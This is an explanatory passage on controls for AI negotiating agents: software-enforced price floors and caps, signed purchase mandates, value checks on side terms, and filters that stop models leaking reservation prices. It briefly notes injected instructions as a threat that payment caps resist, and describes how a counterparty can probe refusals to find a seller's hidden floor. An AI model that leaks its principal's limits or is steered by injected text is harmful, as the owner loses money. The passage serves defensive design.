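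The software also needs the buyer's offer as a number, and if a model extracts that number from the chat, its errors can still affect the sale. Suppose a buyer writes "$430, less $20 for the missing lock" and the model extracts $430. The software then accepts a sale that the buyer believes is at $410. Having buyers type their price and terms into a form solves this, but some buyers will find a form more trouble than a chat.

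### Caps at the point of payment

A firm can also enforce the limit at the point of payment. Payment protocols for agents can do this with a purchase mandate, a record of what the agent may buy and how much it may spend, signed digitally so that others can verify it. This record covers only spending, whereas a negotiator's mandate also covers what to aim for and what to keep secret.

A payment cap doesn't depend on the conversation. If the cap is $550, no injected instruction or miscalculation can release $600. But the cap doesn't stop the buyer's model from agreeing to a higher price. If the model has already accepted $600, the seller may be able to hold the buyer to that price, because the model may have appeared to have the authority to accept it. A payment cap is also of little use to sellers, who lose by handing over goods too cheaply. They can instead release goods only after software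 has checked the sale.

A signed record can also reveal the limit. If the buyer's model shows it to the seller as proof that it may buy, the seller can see the $550 limit and hold out for that amount. A buyer who intends to bargain can avoid this by sending the maximum only to the payment provider, or by signing for the exact price once the two sides agree on it. With the second option, the buyer has to approve every purchase and so loses part of the benefit of delegating.

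A cap on each purchase also does not limit the number of purchases. *Parallelism or Concession?* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) studies a buyer that starts several negotiators at once to obtain one item. Suppose it contacts five sellers and each independently has a 30% chance of accepting. There is an 83% chance that at least one accepts and a 47% chance that at least two do. If two accept, the buyer could owe money for two items, even though each price is within the cap.

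Xu and Zhu's design therefore has the software enforce a common price cap and a limit of one purchase. The software checks each proposed action before sending it and records the ones it rejects, and the models cannot pay on their own. Two sellers may still accept at almost the same moment, and the buyer must then cancel one agreement, so Xu and Zhu include a cost for this in their calculations. Their simulations test how to choose the cap and the number of negotiators, but not how well the enforcement would work, because they leave its engineering to others.

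### Procurement systems in use

Liang and Xu write that systems such as Pactum's and Arkestro's give their agents contract terms, permissible ranges and fallback rules. They also write that Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit manage procurement negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers.

This summary by outside researchers leaves open the most important detail, which is whether the permissible range is a sentence in the prompt or a rule that software enforces. A customer couldn't tell the difference until the model made a mistake. A firm buying such a system can find out by submitting an acceptance outside the range directly, bypassing the model, and seeing whether the contract takes effect.

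Liang and Xu consider profit checks necessary for weak models. They also recommend a maximum number of rounds for all models, rules that send stalled talks to a person, and a final-offer procedure for urgent contracts. They suggest that a profit check could serve as a credible commitment, because a supplier who knows that software will reject any contract below a certain profit has less reason to keep pressing the model for one. They have not tested this. They call for field studies of agents that work inside real approval systems.

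### Terms that a price check leaves out

The bicycle's delivery cost is one example of a cost that a price-only calculation misses. In Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, the command for making an offer has a field for side offers, and the prompt encourages models to explore bonuses and bundles, but the utility formula counts only the price. If a seller with a $420 floor sold for $430 and included a $50 lock, the simulator would record a $10 gain instead of a $40 loss.

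The remedy is to put a value on every term. In the supply contracts, ordinary software can easily calculate the expected revenue for the quantity ordered, and a check against that figure would have blocked the low-demand buyer's proposal to pay $2,400 for 40 units. Payment terms need a value too. A supplier that agrees to wait 60 days instead of 30 for $10,000 is lending the buyer that money for an extra month, which costs the supplier about $100 at 12% a year.

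A value check can also catch clerical errors, such as a unit price entered as the total, but only for the side that loses by them. If a contract says 40 units for a total of $45, the seller's program calculates a loss of $1,155 and blocks it. The buyer's program calculates a profit of more than $2,000 and lets it pass, leaving the buyer with a contract that the seller will certainly dispute. The check should therefore also hold offers that look too good.

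Someone has to supply these values and keep them up to date, and every term without one goes to a person for approval. If a model instead estimated the missing values from the conversation, a counterpart could influence the check through its messages, for example by claiming that delivery is free.

### Promises and secrets in messages

The check applies only to structured actions. If the model writes "Deal at $400, collect it tomorrow" without submitting an action, the program has no price to compare with the floor, but the buyer may reasonably believe the owner has sold the bicycle.

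Software can easily miss an agreement made in prose. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three conversations that their program had marked as failures in one set of 30 unstructured negotiations, and found that two had ended in a clear agreement. In one, the model announced the agreed division without using the word ACCEPT. In the other, it used the word but not on a line of its own. Such errors make the success rate in an experiment too low, and in a real sale they could leave the owner with a commitment that no software has checked.

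The usual remedy is to announce before bargaining starts that only offers submitted through the form and confirmed by the system are binding. A program can add this notice to every message or check that the model has included it. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) argues that a regular expression, a pattern that software matches against text, is better than a second model at checking required wording. A fluent model tends to paraphrase such wording, and a judge built from the same model would overlook the change.

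The rule adds a step for the buyer and doesn't entirely remove the risk. If the model writes "never mind the notice, this is final", the buyer can argue that the notice no longer applied. The program can also hold messages that contain phrases such as "it's yours", but it will sometimes hold harmless ones.

Protecting secrets requires a filter on message content, as Liu points out. His measure of disclosure could serve as one if it ran before each message went out. It would stop "$420 is the lowest I can accept" but let through "a little over four hundred", which tells the buyer almost as much. A model acting as judge could catch the paraphrase, and Liu wrote a prompt for one. But the judge would add a model call to each message and could make mistakes.

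Filters also stop messages that they should pass. Liu's measure at first flagged sentences that only repeated a counterpart's offer, if that offer happened to equal the limit, so he tightened it. In a live system, the model would have had to rewrite those sentences for no reason.

Once software enforces the floor, a firm can leave it out of the prompt. The bicycle model would have only the $500 figure and an instruction to submit anything lower for approval, while the program stored the $420 floor. The model then could not reveal the floor, which would be the most damaging disclosure. But it could still reveal the $500, as Liu's models did with their authority limits in up to 20% of negotiations, and it would waste turns on offers the program would block. Liu did not test this arrangement.

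The bluntest filter is a ban on messages. When Liang and Xu limited their models to numbers, agreement fell only slightly. Not every negotiator did worse without messages. As a buyer, GPT-5-mini took 51.3% of the surplus without them and 41.9% with them, and five of the nine models showed no detectable change in how they divided the surplus. A firm may lose little by removing the chat when a contract has two numerical terms, but it would lose much more in a dispute such as Ethan's, where the counterpart has to see documents before it will lower the bill.

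### Poor deals and wrong limits

A check that enforces only the reservation value will allow every poor deal that stays within it. The software can prevent some of those deals by enforcing a stricter limit based on the alternatives, as Xu and Zhu do with their price cap.

Suppose that a shop needs one item worth $600 to it, that sellers' minimum prices are spread evenly between $300 and $500, and that negotiating costs nothing. A cap of *b* dollars tempts each seller with probability (*b* − 300)/200. If the shop contacts *m* sellers and pays the cap whenever at least one accepts, its expected profit is

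(600 − *b*) × (1 − ((500 − *b*)/200)ᵐ).

The best cap falls as the number of sellers rises:

| Sellers contacted | Best price cap | Chance of a purchase | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $450 | 75% | $113 |
| 2 | $413 | 81% | $152 |
| 5 | $374 | 90% | $204 |

The shop's reservation value is $600 throughout. A check set at $600 would let a model pay $580 to a seller who would have taken $350, while the $374 cap would not. The same reasoning suggests that the bicycle's owner should set a higher floor when several buyers are interested. But a stricter limit also blocks some good deals, and setting it requires an estimate of what the other side will accept. If the sellers' minimum prices were actually between $400 and $600, a model capped at $374 would never buy anything, even though most of those sellers would have offered the shop a profitable price.

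Software also enforces a limit that was entered incorrectly. If the owner types $240 in place of $420, the program stops blocking an offer of $250. The ask-first band helps in this case, because the program still holds the offer for approval and the owner will probably notice the mistake. With only one limit, the sale would go through.

A program can ask for confirmation when a floor is less than half the list price. If the owner of a bicycle listed at $600 meant to enter a floor of $420, this check would catch $240 but not $402. Comparing the floor with recent sales of similar bicycles could show that even $420 was too low. That takes a few minutes for one bicycle, but a firm with thousands of products would need reliable cost data, and its program would apply any errors in those data to every negotiation.

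### What refusals reveal

A perfectly enforced limit is also easier for the other party to find. Suppose the program instantly blocks every offer below $420, holds offers between $420 and $499 while it asks the owner, and lets higher offers through immediately. A buyer who gets an instant refusal at $410 and "let me check" at $430 can tell that the floor lies between them. A buyer who starts with a range of $300 to $600 can find the floor to within a dollar in nine offers by halving the gap each time.

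The program can make this harder by answering refused and held offers in the same words and after the same delay, though every buyer then waits, including those whose offers had no chance. The program can also limit how many offers each buyer makes. Such stopping rules are easy to run outside the model. In one scenario of *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, a detector ended deadlocked talks at the third message. But a limit on offers will cut off some honest buyers who raise their offers slowly, and a dishonest buyer can return under another name.

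Random variation helps only if the program applies it carefully. Suppose it draws a hidden minimum between $420 and $450 and refuses anything lower. If it makes a new draw for each conversation, a buyer with many accounts can keep offering $421 until one of the draws allows it. If it makes a single draw for the bicycle, say $437, the buyer can't get a lower price by trying again, and any sale leaves the owner at least $17 of surplus. However, the owner loses every buyer whose maximum is between $420 and $436.
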